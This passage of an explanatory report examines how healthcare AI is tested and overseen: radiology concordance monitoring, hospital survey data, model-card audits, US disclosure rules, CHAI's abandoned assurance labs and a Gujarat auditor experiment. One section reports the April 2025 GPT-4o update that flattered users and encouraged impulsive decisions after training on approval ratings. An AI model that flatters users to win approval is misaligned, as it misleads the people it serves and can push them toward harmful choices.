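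The AI and the radiologist can also agree on a wrong answer. For example, a radiologist who sees the AI's result before writing the report may be swayed by it. The language model can misread reports too, which the ACR acknowledges, and the ACR says it tests and monitors the models. Comparisons between hospitals remain useful if misreadings are equally common everywhere, but a hospital whose radiologists write in an unusual style could look worse than it is.

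Assess-AI has been running since late 2024 and should have found some failures by now, but the ACR has mainly described its design in public. Coombs and colleagues, two of whom work for the ACR, illustrate its value with a hypothetical example in which a scanner upgrade lowers concordance. Assess-AI is promising, but it will have no public record of catching failures until the ACR or its members publish real cases. Cost should not be a major obstacle for hospitals, since fees range from $1,500 to $12,500 depending on the number of sites and radiologists, plus $500 to register. Staff time for investigating disagreements probably costs more.

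### How many hospitals test their own models

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their information technology each year. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024. The association asked those hospitals how many of their models they had evaluated.

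| | All or most models | Some or few models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 63% | 17% |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 71% | 11% |
| Bias, 2023 | 44% | 29% |
| Bias, 2024 | 57% | 17% |
| Monitoring after launch, 2024 | 58% | 20% |

The commonly quoted figures of 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias come from a 2025 study by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs*, which MedTech Dive covered. The study used the same 2023 survey as Chang and colleagues, and its figures are close to the shares in the table for hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models. About 20% of hospitals reported no accuracy check in 2023, so the 61% figure does not mean that the other 39% had never checked a model's accuracy.

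In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI. Of these, 82% said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 15% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that reported evaluating none. For bias, 21% didn't know. The person answering was typically the chief information officer, and an officer who doesn't know whether anyone has tested the hospital's models is unlikely to be acting on the results. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 29% couldn't say that they had checked most of their models for accuracy, which is about a fifth of all American hospitals.

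Small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to report local evaluation. So were critical access hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and are far from any other hospital, and hospitals that don't use Epic, the leading records vendor. These hospitals were also less likely to use predictive AI at all. 37% of independent hospitals did, compared with 86% of those in multi-hospital systems. So the lack of testing affects fewer patients than it would if all hospitals used predictive AI at the same rate, but it is concentrated in hospitals where staff have the least capacity to notice a bad model.

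The true rates of testing are probably lower than those in the table. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024, and although Chang and colleagues weighted the results for size, location and similar features, hospitals that take AI governance seriously may have been more likely to respond. The published shares also don't measure the quality of the testing, so a hospital that checked 30 patients counts the same as one that checked 30,000. They don't show how many evaluations found a fault or led a hospital to switch a model off, so even a rate of 100% would not prove that local testing catches failures.

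The table covers only predictive AI, and hospitals have since moved quickly into generative AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was AI scribes, at 73%. Scribes are harder to check than risk scores, so local testing of them may well be rarer.

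### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some failures are likely to get past both developers and sector labs before release. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained publicly within days, and on 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

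In its account of the episode, OpenAI said that its standard evaluations had looked good and that the small share of users who got the new version in an A/B test had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that measured flattery, and it gave more weight to the positive results. It thought one likely cause of the problem was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

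A larger A/B test might not have helped, because the test measured approval and the model had become better at winning it through flattery, which people tend to like. The harm would show up in what people did later, such as quitting a job after a chatbot praised a poor plan.

A healthcare lab would have had little chance of catching this fault. The update was live for about three days before OpenAI began to withdraw it, while a test in Singapore's Sandbox can take up to three months. The fault was also not specific to any one sector, and a lab checking medical facts could have passed a model that gave correct doses in a fawning tone. A lab for mental health chatbots might have done better, for instance by testing how the model responds to a user who says he has stopped taking his medication. But it would have needed access to the new version before launch, and OpenAI would have had to wait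 for the result.

The fault could have been found in advance. OpenAI's expert testers partly noticed it, and a test for flattery would not have been hard to write. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add such tests, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to testers' impressions. The episode was therefore partly a failure to act on a warning, which more testing would not have fixed. Laws that require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents might not have helped either, because a flattering chatbot would not clearly count as one.

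Deployers can protect themselves from such sudden changes by using a fixed version of a model, which does not change when the developer updates its consumer chatbot. If the vendor switches versions, the hospital can rerun a small set of its own cases before using the new one, much as sites using PACS-AI run ten benchmark examinations before they use a new model. This would reveal a large change in the answers to those cases. To find faults that the cases do not cover, the deployer still depends on users to complain and on someone to read the complaints.

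## Audits of model cards and registries

A hospital can look for weaknesses in the developer's documentation before buying a product. A model card puts this information in a standard order, which makes gaps easier to see, but it is only as good as the developer's answers.

### One completed card

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) uses a card for a brain-bleed detector as the worked example for its Applied Model Card. The card, Aidoc's *BriefCase-Triage for Intracranial Hemorrhage (ICH)*, describes software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans and notifies specialists so they can read urgent scans sooner. The specialists still read every scan themselves.

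The card opens with the product's version, release date and regulatory approvals. It then covers intended users and patients, warnings, the model and its data, monitoring, security and funding. Test results come last, grouped under usefulness, fairness and safety. A buyer can check only some of the entries.

| Field | Aidoc's entry | How a buyer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | FDA clearance K221240, May 2022 | Look it up in the FDA's public records |
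| Suitable scans | Adults, scanners with at least 64 slices, slices 0.625 to 5 mm thick | Compare with the hospital's own patients and scanners |
| Accuracy | Sensitivity 96.2%, specificity 94.8% on 220 cases from five American sites | Read the FDA summary, then test on local scans |
| Training data | More than 10,000 scans from several parts of the world | Ask Aidoc, which treats the exact size of its training sets as proprietary |
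| Monitoring | A team watches performance around the clock | Ask for the results, which the card omits |
| Known biases | "None" | Test the groups that Aidoc did not |

The entries that a buyer can check match the FDA record. Innolitics' *K221240*, a copy of that record, gives the same date, number of cases and number of sites.

The accuracy figures imply that 104 of the 220 test scans showed a bleed, and that the software found 100 of these and raised six false alarms on the other 116 scans. That makes 94% of its alerts correct, in a test where nearly half of the scans showed a bleed. In a hospital where 5% of head scans show one, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about half of the alerts correct. The card lists positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, as one of the study's secondary measures but doesn't give the figure.

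The fairness result is also weak. Aidoc found no statistically significant difference in performance by age, gender or location, but 104 bleeds spread evenly over five sites would be only about 21 per site. Even if the software had missed none of the 21 at one site, its true miss rate there could still have been as high as 13%.

Aidoc listed "None" under known biases, but it couldn't have checked for racial differences in this test because it had no data on the patients' race. "Not tested for race" would have been a more useful entry. Aidoc says that image files don't record race, which is a real obstacle, although the hospitals that supplied the scans might have been able to link them to patients' records.

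Other entries look careless. The exclusion criteria mention badly timed contrast injections, but this product only reads scans taken without contrast. The card lists the clinical risk as "Low, Class II", although Class II is the middle of the FDA's three classes. It also presents a fall in average notification time from 268 to 34 seconds as an improvement on standard care, when the comparison was with an earlier cleared device. CHAI notes at the end of the card that its examples are still under review and that it endorses none of them. But developers will copy this card, so CHAI should correct it.

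### What the registry checks

CHAI's *Case Study* (2026) states that its registry does not certify products or tell a hospital which one to choose. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards* reports that when the registry launched in 2025, CHAI was testing software that flags incomplete cards, with a person reviewing the flags. A completeness check can find an empty field, but it can't verify that an entry such as "None" is true.

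Outsiders cannot easily count the model cards in CHAI's registry. CHAI's *API Reference* explains how developers can submit cards automatically but documents no public way to list or download them. Anyone who needs bulk access has to email CHAI. This makes it hard to work out what share of healthcare AI products the registry covers, or to audit all the cards for missing fields. Publishing a downloadable list would fix both problems with little effort.

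CHAI lists 36 organisations that support its model card registry, but only about a dozen are health systems. Many of the others are vendors, including Aidoc. California's attorney general has written, incorrectly, that CHAI deployed its cards in 36 health systems. Supporting the registry also doesn't show that an organisation uses the cards when it buys AI.

Britain's Royal College of Radiologists also has a registry. Its entry for the same type of Aidoc product, *Aidoc ICH*, names an NHS trust in London that began a pilot in May 2023, so a buyer could ask the trust how it went. CHAI's example card names no hospital that uses the product. But the British entry leaves the product version and clinical usage blank. It also puts the product in Europe's lowest risk class, while Aidoc's card puts it in the next class up. Both may have been right when written, because the British entry dates from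 February 2024 and cites Europe's older device rules.

### What product documents leave out

Several research teams have compared larger sets of product documents with published reporting standards. Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, examined Epic's summaries of 12 of its most commonly used prediction models. The median summary covered 39% of the 220 items compiled from 15 reporting guidelines.

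That percentage makes Epic's reporting look worse than it was, because 77 of the 220 items appeared in only one guideline. Every summary gave the model's intended use, the definition of its outcome, its AUC and an internal validation. Half or fewer reported external validation, measures of uncertainty or how the model handled missing data. The summaries also often omitted results for subgroups, such as by sex or by race and ethnicity. So a hospital could learn what a model was for and how well it performed on Epic's data, but often not where it might fail.

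European products had similar gaps. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) scored the public documents for 14 radiology products against 55 questions. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Information about training data, ethical questions and limits on use was often missing, and few documents warned about particular patient groups or medical settings. Vendors may give customers more information in private, which the scores would not reflect.

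FDA documents are little better at reporting subgroup results. In 2025, Windecker and colleagues found that only 29% of the 505 AI devices with a reported clinical performance study had results by sex, and only 23% had results by age group.

An independent Dutch-run register, now called the Health AI Register, links radiology AI products approved for sale in Europe to published research, and it shows some improvement in the evidence behind them. When van Leeuwen and colleagues analysed 100 of its products in 2021, only 36 had any peer-reviewed evidence. When Antonissen and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2025, 66% of 173 products had some. A published study can still be small, favourable to the product or written by the vendor. In the 2021 analysis, about half of the papers had a vendor as author or funder.

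The documents in these audits most consistently lack subgroup results and information about where a product might not work. Context-specific testing needs this information. But the audits examined only documents, so they can't show that a badly documented product performs worse. The FDA recall studies don't settle that question either.

### Fifteen health systems review AI products

In 2026 CHAI brought together 15 health systems to compare how they evaluate AI before buying it. The health systems reported spending two weeks to two months evaluating a single product. Gathering information took longer than the legal or technical review, because documents were missing and staff had to keep going back to vendors.

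The health systems mostly asked the same questions, such as how the developer validated the model, what its limits are and what happens if its performance changes. Vendors answered them through security questionnaires, product documents and calls. A shared model card could save some of this work. Nabla, which sells an AI scribe, told CHAI that most of the information for its card already existed but "just wasn't formal".

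CHAI runs the registry, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its account doesn't compare reviews with and without a card, or break down the two weeks to two months. CHAI could settle the matter by asking the same 15 systems to time their next few reviews.

Participants also wanted the cards to cover more about continuous monitoring, incident response, and how the vendor governs itself and manages data. These topics concern what happens after purchase, when a hospital is most likely to discover a local fault.

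CHAI doesn't report whether any of the reviews found a fault or led a hospital to reject a product. Faster paperwork would help indirectly if staff spent the saved weeks on testing, but it could also mean only that hospitals buy sooner.

### How a card can lead to a catch

A hospital can use a model card to decide what to test, although the card is not itself a test. Aidoc's card gives results by age, gender and location but not by make of scanner. The mammography AI in the Swiss study did much worse on one make of scanner than on the others, so a hospital with an unusual scanner has good reason to ask Aidoc for results by make.

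If Aidoc has none, the hospital could run the software on 50 confirmed bleeds from that scanner. At the sensitivity stated on the card, it should miss about two. It would miss eight or more in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests, so a result that bad would point to a problem with the scanner or the set-up. The hospital would find the problem through its own test, but staff would know where to look because of the gap in the card.

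Model cards can reveal a bad training target in the same way. A card for the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited would have listed healthcare costs as the predicted outcome, and a careful buyer might have asked whether costs reflect illness.

A model card only helps if somebody reads it critically and has the time and data to follow up. In a hospital without such staff, a tidy card could even do harm by making an untested product look tested.

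A card also describes a product before the hospital starts using it, and some problems show up only in records of use. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, is piloting AI in decisions about whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and that approvals reached 84% after human review, citing records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The process passes doubtful requests to people, so this isn't necessarily a malfunction, but it shows how much patients depend on the reviewers. Aidoc's card has no field for a figure like this.

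### The federal disclosure rule

Since January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 has required companies that sell certified health records software to disclose information about the predictive tools they supply with it, so American hospitals no longer have to rely entirely on voluntary model cards. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the certification programme. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified software.

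The rule covers 31 "source attributes", including who built and funded the tool, its intended use, its training data, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users must be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software. Developers must also manage the risks of these tools. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the rule's broad definition of a predictive tool, which covers any technology that learns from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. CHAI designed its card to help developers meet the rule.

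HTI-1 has two limits. First, ONC certifies the records software, not the tool inside it, as ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023) explained when the agency proposed the rule. A company could therefore comply by accurately disclosing that its sepsis alert performs badly. Second, the rule does not cover many products that hospitals buy separately. Aidoc's registry listing describes its brain-bleed detector as independent of any particular records system, so a hospital that bought it directly from Aidoc would probably get no HTI-1 disclosure.

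### The case for and against removing it

In December 2025 the government proposed a new rule, HTI-5, to repeal the disclosure requirement. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the rule would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and "fully" removed the model card requirements. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected in a letter of 27 February 2026, in which he answered the government's four reasons (California Department of Justice, 2026).

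The government mainly argued that nobody uses the information. ONC wrote that most clinicians lack the time or training to use it, and that no public evidence showed that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened a source attribute. ONC added that no published research showed the requirement had improved how hospitals evaluate AI. But the requirement had been in force for less than a year, which left very little time to study it. Clinicians' use is also a poor measure of the requirement's value, because the staff who choose and oversee a hospital's AI have much more use for the information.

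Bonta's evidence doesn't prove that anyone used the disclosures either. His office began questioning Californian hospitals in 2022 and learned that many relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased and had little insight into how the models worked. Some had removed race from their data without reporting any check on whether this reduced bias. The inquiry began more than two years before HTI-1's disclosures became compulsory, so it shows that hospitals needed information but not whether the rule provided it. Bonta also cites a CHAI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The respondents were members of an organisation that promotes transparency, and their ratings don't show whether they would read the 31 attributes.

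CHAI's exercise with 15 health systems is better evidence, and it supports both sides. Hospital staff clearly want this information, since they spend weeks trying to get it. But CHAI described the exercise in August 2026, more than a year and a half after HTI-1 took effect, so the rule had not solved the problem. The rule's narrow scope is one likely reason.

The government also objected that HTI-1 burdened certified records companies with a duty that other technology firms selling similar AI to hospitals did not have. That is unfair to the certified companies. Bonta replied that the government should not settle for the "lowest common denominator", but this doesn't make the difference in treatment fair. Extending the duty to the other firms would have removed the unfairness, although ONC's certification programme covers only firms that choose to take part.

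The remaining argument was that disclosure slows innovation. Bonta replied that removing the rule moves work from developers to hospitals, which must still make reasonable efforts under a federal anti-discrimination rule to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex or age. He is right that the work moves, because each hospital has to ask for information that a developer could have written once for thousands of hospitals to read.

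### The position now

ONC released the final version of HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. It is milder than the proposal in most respects, removing 14 criteria instead of 34, but it still repeals the model card requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule also ends the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The government expects the rule as a whole to save $1.55 billion, so this figure doesn't show what model cards cost.

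According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters on the model card requirement opposed removing it. ONC acknowledged that transparency is valuable but maintained that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule. This leaves a gap, because many decision-support tools in records software fall outside the FDA's medical device review.

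The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so HTI-1's disclosure duty remains in force until then. Nonalgorithmic suggests that after that date hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with each model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and will depend more on what developers choose to publish, including through CHAI's registry.

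## Case history of the Coalition for Health AI's planned lab network

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) planned a national network of assurance labs to run tests that model cards could report. CHAI dropped the plan in early 2025, and the one testing service that grew out of it has no published results.

### The plan for 30 labs

The original proposal was cautious. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, which several of CHAI's leaders published in JAMA in December 2023, suggested starting with a few labs that would try different approaches, according to Applied Clinical Trials. The paper also listed alternatives, such as commercial and government-run labs.

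CHAI relaunched as a nonprofit in March 2024 under Brian Anderson, a former family doctor who had helped found it in 2021. That month Anderson said he expected about 30 labs within the year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. He compared the labs to Consumer Reports, the American product-testing magazine, and said CHAI would publish a report card for every model in a public registry and help hospitals with external and local validation.

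By August, CHAI aimed to have two labs by the end of 2024, and about 32 organisations were interested in running one. It missed that target too. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* reports that about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in Las Vegas in October and were still debating who the labs' customers would be.

CHAI's funding raised questions about its independence. Its founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Some startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, on terms that CHAI has not disclosed. If CHAI earns more when these startups sell more, it has a financial reason to recommend them.

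The labs themselves would have had a similar problem. Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* names Duke, Mayo and Stanford as planned hosts. All three are among the most prolific developers of health algorithms, so a vendor could have ended up sending its product to a competitor for testing.

### What the BeeKeeperAI partnership could test

In May 2025 CHAI certified its first testing service. BeeKeeperAI, a company spun out of the University of California, San Francisco, supplied the software, called EscrowAI. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta supplied the patient data. The service began with models for chronic heart failure.

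CHAI's *BeeKeeperAI* explains how a test works. The developer specifies the data its model needs. The medical school assembles patient records and attests that they meet the specification. The model then runs inside the school's computing environment, so the developer never sees the records and the school never sees how the model works. EscrowAI keeps a permanent record of each run, including the versions of the model and the data.

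The records cover patients' medical histories, demographic details and social circumstances (BeeKeeperAI). External validation on these records could therefore have shown, for example, that a model for predicting readmissions did worse for poorer patients, or worse in Atlanta than in New York.

The test uses records from two medical schools, in New York and Atlanta, and not from the hospital that wants to buy the model, so it is not local validation. A hospital in rural Kansas would learn how the model performs on patients in those two cities. Fierce Healthcare described the data as nationally representative, which is hard to believe of records from two large eastern cities. The test also leaves out the buyer's data feeds, alert thresholds and staff.

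A hospital can install EscrowAI and use it to test outside models on its own records, but small hospitals lack the staff to assemble those records, check them and attest to their quality.

Mount Sinai also invests in BeeKeeperAI, as both BeeKeeperAI and CHAI disclose. It supplies the test data while owning part of a company that depends on repeat business from developers. CHAI's rules require both sides to declare such interests in writing and forbid payments tied to a favourable result. If BeeKeeperAI fails to enforce the rules, CHAI can warn it, then suspend its certification for three months, then remove the certification for at least a year. But under the rules, each medical school vouches for its own data, and no one else routinely checks it.

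### No published results

When the service launched, it had no models in testing and none in the pipeline. Michael Blum, BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, said this was because many startups' products were less finished than they claimed, and because companies that had begun selling feared that another validation "could create waves for them". The second reason is more worrying, because hospitals most need testing for products already in use.

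CHAI also let the vendor decide whether and when to publish its results, abandoning the public report cards Anderson had promised 14 months earlier.

As of December 2026, there are no published reports of the service finding a failure in an AI system or passing one. The press releases and posts listed on the website of Blum's company include two about the programme, both announcing its launch. CHAI still says the two schools are establishing the heart-failure data set, although Blum said at the launch that they had already curated it. CHAI's description may be out of date, since it also refers to a security certification due in August 2025 as still to come.

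A developer may have used the service privately, found a fault and fixed it. If so, the developer benefited but other hospitals and vendors learned nothing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reports that CHAI had certified two labs by October 2025, but that figure is of little use without the number of models the labs tested.

### Why CHAI dropped the labs

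Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the plan collapsed near the start of 2025, after a series of conversations. CHAI announced nothing about the collapse until June, and on 3 June Anderson still told members that "the assurance labs are not dead". His later explanations may be sincere, but they need checking against what happened.

His main explanation is weak demand. CHAI had expected doctors and nurses to care most about testing before purchase, but found they cared more about monitoring afterwards. BeeKeeperAI's empty pipeline is consistent with this, but it is evidence of weak demand from developers, who pay for the tests, not from hospitals. The 15 health systems that CHAI brought together in 2026 reported spending up to two months evaluating a single product before buying it. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said in 2024 that he knew of no American health system able to do the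 validation that AI requires, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). So hospitals clearly needed the information, but it is less clear whether they would have paid a lab for it.

Anderson also points to cost. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Such costs are a good reason to work on cheaper monitoring, but they do little to justify giving up on shared testing, which would have saved hospitals from each paying for the same work.

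The labs' finances may have been a bigger problem. CHAI expected an evaluation to cost thousands of dollars, not millions (Health Podcast Network). A lab that charged $10,000 per evaluation and spent $1 million a year on staff, data and computing would need 100 evaluations a year to break even, and 30 such labs would need 3,000. The FDA had authorised only about 950 AI devices in total by August 2024. Many health AI products never go through the FDA, so the market is larger, but 3,000 paid evaluations a year is still a lot to expect of a voluntary service. Specialising would have made this worse. Participants at the Las Vegas meeting doubted that a lab with deep expertise in one kind of imaging algorithm could support itself.

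They also disagreed about who should pay. Most thought a developer seeking FDA approval would pay for its own test. When a hospital wanted a product tested before buying it, some said the hospital should pay, because a vendor that pays may expect the lab's approval in return. Others wanted the companies that profit from the products to contribute. One doctor suggested splitting the cost, with the developer's share rising over time. If the vendor pays, it will probably raise its prices, so hospitals may bear the cost either way, but the choice of payer still affects whom the lab has to please.

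Neither hospitals nor companies wanted to expose their intellectual property to a lab inside a competing institution. This looks like the least important of the obstacles, because EscrowAI was built to solve this problem and still launched with no models to test.

The remaining explanation is political. Republican members of Congress had attacked the plan throughout 2024, and Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 removed its federal supporters. Days earlier, the outgoing administration had said in its health AI strategy that the health department might consider rules to support public-private validation. Developers that expected such rules had a reason to get their products tested early. Once the rules became unlikely, testing offered developers some marketing value but a real risk of embarrassment. The political and commercial explanations are therefore probably parts of the same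 explanation, since few developers would volunteer for a test that nobody required.

### The critics' case and CHAI's replies

Startups and their investors objected first. Reader (2024) reported in March that CHAI had left them out of the planning. The venture capital firm a16z argued that companies such as Google and Microsoft would gain control over which AI products reached the market. In May, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican member of Congress, saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control its own regulation (Gizmodo, *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*). Later that year, she and three colleagues asked the health department to withdraw its support for CHAI's labs (Fox, *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*), arguing that the labs could create conflicts of interest and erode public trust (Becker's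 Hospital Review, *Proposal for AI regulation in healthcare draws Republican criticism*).

In an October 2025 Washington Examiner article, Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, accused CHAI of acting as a "quasi-regulatory" body and said they would not make taxpayers fund assurance labs. They pointed out that officials appointed by the Biden administration had sat on CHAI's board while the health department was planning outside audits of AI developers. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, accused CHAI of trying to "build a regulatory cartel" (Periop Leader (2025)). Microsoft and Amazon then left CHAI.

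Anderson replied that CHAI brings people together to agree on good practice and regulates nobody. He said CHAI had met officials at the government's request, and that no hospital or other care provider had left the coalition after the attack. CHAI had also said its biggest technology members would not test their smaller competitors' products. The two officials on its board had no votes, and both had resigned in July 2024, more than a year before O'Neill and Makary wrote.

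No vendor needed CHAI's approval to sell its product, and hardly any sought it, so the cartel charge does not fit what happened. The critics had a stronger case about what the labs could have become. If the health department had made testing compulsory and recognised only CHAI's labs, the hospitals hosting those labs would have had real power over competing developers.

O'Neill and Makary offered less on how hospitals should find out whether a product works. In *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, they cite favourable reports from the FDA's own scientists, and the thousands who use one tool every day, as evidence that AI was already helping those scientists. Neither measures how often the tool is wrong. Daily use doesn't show that a tool is accurate, since many hospitals also relied on Epic's first sepsis model every day.

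### How Gujarat changed what auditors reported

An experiment on factory pollution gives much better evidence about paid testers than anything yet available on AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain highly polluting plants must hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Even so, audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors were presumably making them up.

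Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants and made four changes for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that other plants paid on average.
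- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. This is strong evidence that the system made the difference, rather than the honesty or skill of particular auditors.

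The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was small.

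Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could pocket higher pay if nobody checked their readings, and checks would have less effect if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. The package cost about $1,300 per plant.

### How far the lesson carries to AI

BeeKeeperAI's service resembles the old system in Gujarat in some ways. The developer decides whether to have a test, pays for it and controls the results. CHAI relies on written rules and the threat of decertification, but Gujarat had both when more than a quarter of the readings were false. CHAI's conflict-of-interest policy is better than none, but the experiment gives good reason to doubt that it is enough.

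Repeat checks should be easier for AI than for factories. A plant's emissions change from day to day, but a second tester could run the same version of a model on the same records, and EscrowAI already logs both. A rerun would expose an altered score but not badly chosen patients or wrong diagnoses in the records, so the second tester would also need clinicians to review a sample of the charts. Honest testers could still disagree if they used different definitions, as the studies of sepsis models show.

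Other differences make the lesson harder to apply. Gujarat's plants risked closure if they did not submit an audit, and about 30% still submitted none. A vendor that dislikes its assigned lab can skip a voluntary test. The experiment reduced false reports, but the main problem with CHAI's service is that it has produced no reports, so better incentives for testers would not have brought BeeKeeperAI more work.

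The design therefore needs someone with the power to require testing. A large buyer such as Supply Ontario could charge every bidder a fee, choose the lab itself and have a second lab repeat one test in five. If each test cost $10,000, the repeats would add an average of $2,000 per product. A legislature could do the same for a whole market. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). They would benefit from deciding who picks and pays the auditors before the auditors build businesses that depend on pleasing developers.

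### What took the network's place

CHAI turned to helping hospitals manage the AI they already had. In June 2025 it named four more companies, Signal1, Complira (then called LensAI), ALIGNMT AI and Ferrum, as "assurance resource providers". Most of the programmes that have taken the place of the planned labs, whether run by CHAI or by other organisations, examine how a hospital or developer works rather than how accurate a product is.

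| Programme | What it examines | Does it test a product? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission certification | A healthcare organisation's governance of AI | No |
| URAC accreditation | A hospital's or developer's processes | No |
| CHAI's playbooks | Nothing directly; they give hospitals guidance | No |
| Governance companies such as Signal1 | AI tools in use at a client hospital | Yes, if the hospital measures performance |
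| State sandboxes | A product in supervised use | Yes |

The governance companies come closest to local validation, because they work with the hospital's own tools. Mara Lederman of Signal1 describes health systems that are moving from 50 AI tools to 100 or 300 and cannot see how well the tools perform. Software that tracks every tool could reveal when one has stopped working. But it monitors tools only after a hospital has bought them, it covers only hospitals that pay for it, and neither the hospital nor the company has to publish the findings. In February 2026 CHAI asked these companies to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified and began replacing the certification scheme with a broader "Partner Program".

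CHAI's partnership with the Joint Commission could affect far more hospitals than 30 labs would have. The two announced it in June 2025 and aimed to bring AI guidance to more than 80% of American healthcare organisations (Joint Commission (2025)). They published the guidance that September, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*. Certification began in June 2026. At the same time, CHAI released playbooks on oversight committees, risk assessments, data use and the supervision of vendors, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman.

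Leaders of the Joint Commission say that the certification should work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems (Olsen 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). A small clinic can write a policy and appoint a committee, but it may have nobody to test the product. The American Heart Association's lab tests products, but only for heart and related conditions.

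CHAI's announcement of its 2025 results shows how much its priorities have changed. It lists more than 1,000 active working group members and 650 meeting attendees, but does not mention any products tested or faults found (CHAI, 2026).

State sandboxes do test products. A sandbox lets a company try an AI system for a limited time, under a regulator's supervision, in a use that the law would otherwise prohibit (Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI*). Utah has the best-known one. Since January 2026, it has allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, covering about 190 common drugs. The safeguards include physician review of the first 250 renewals, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*. Even if the physicians found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%,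 or 1,200 wrong renewals in every 100,000.

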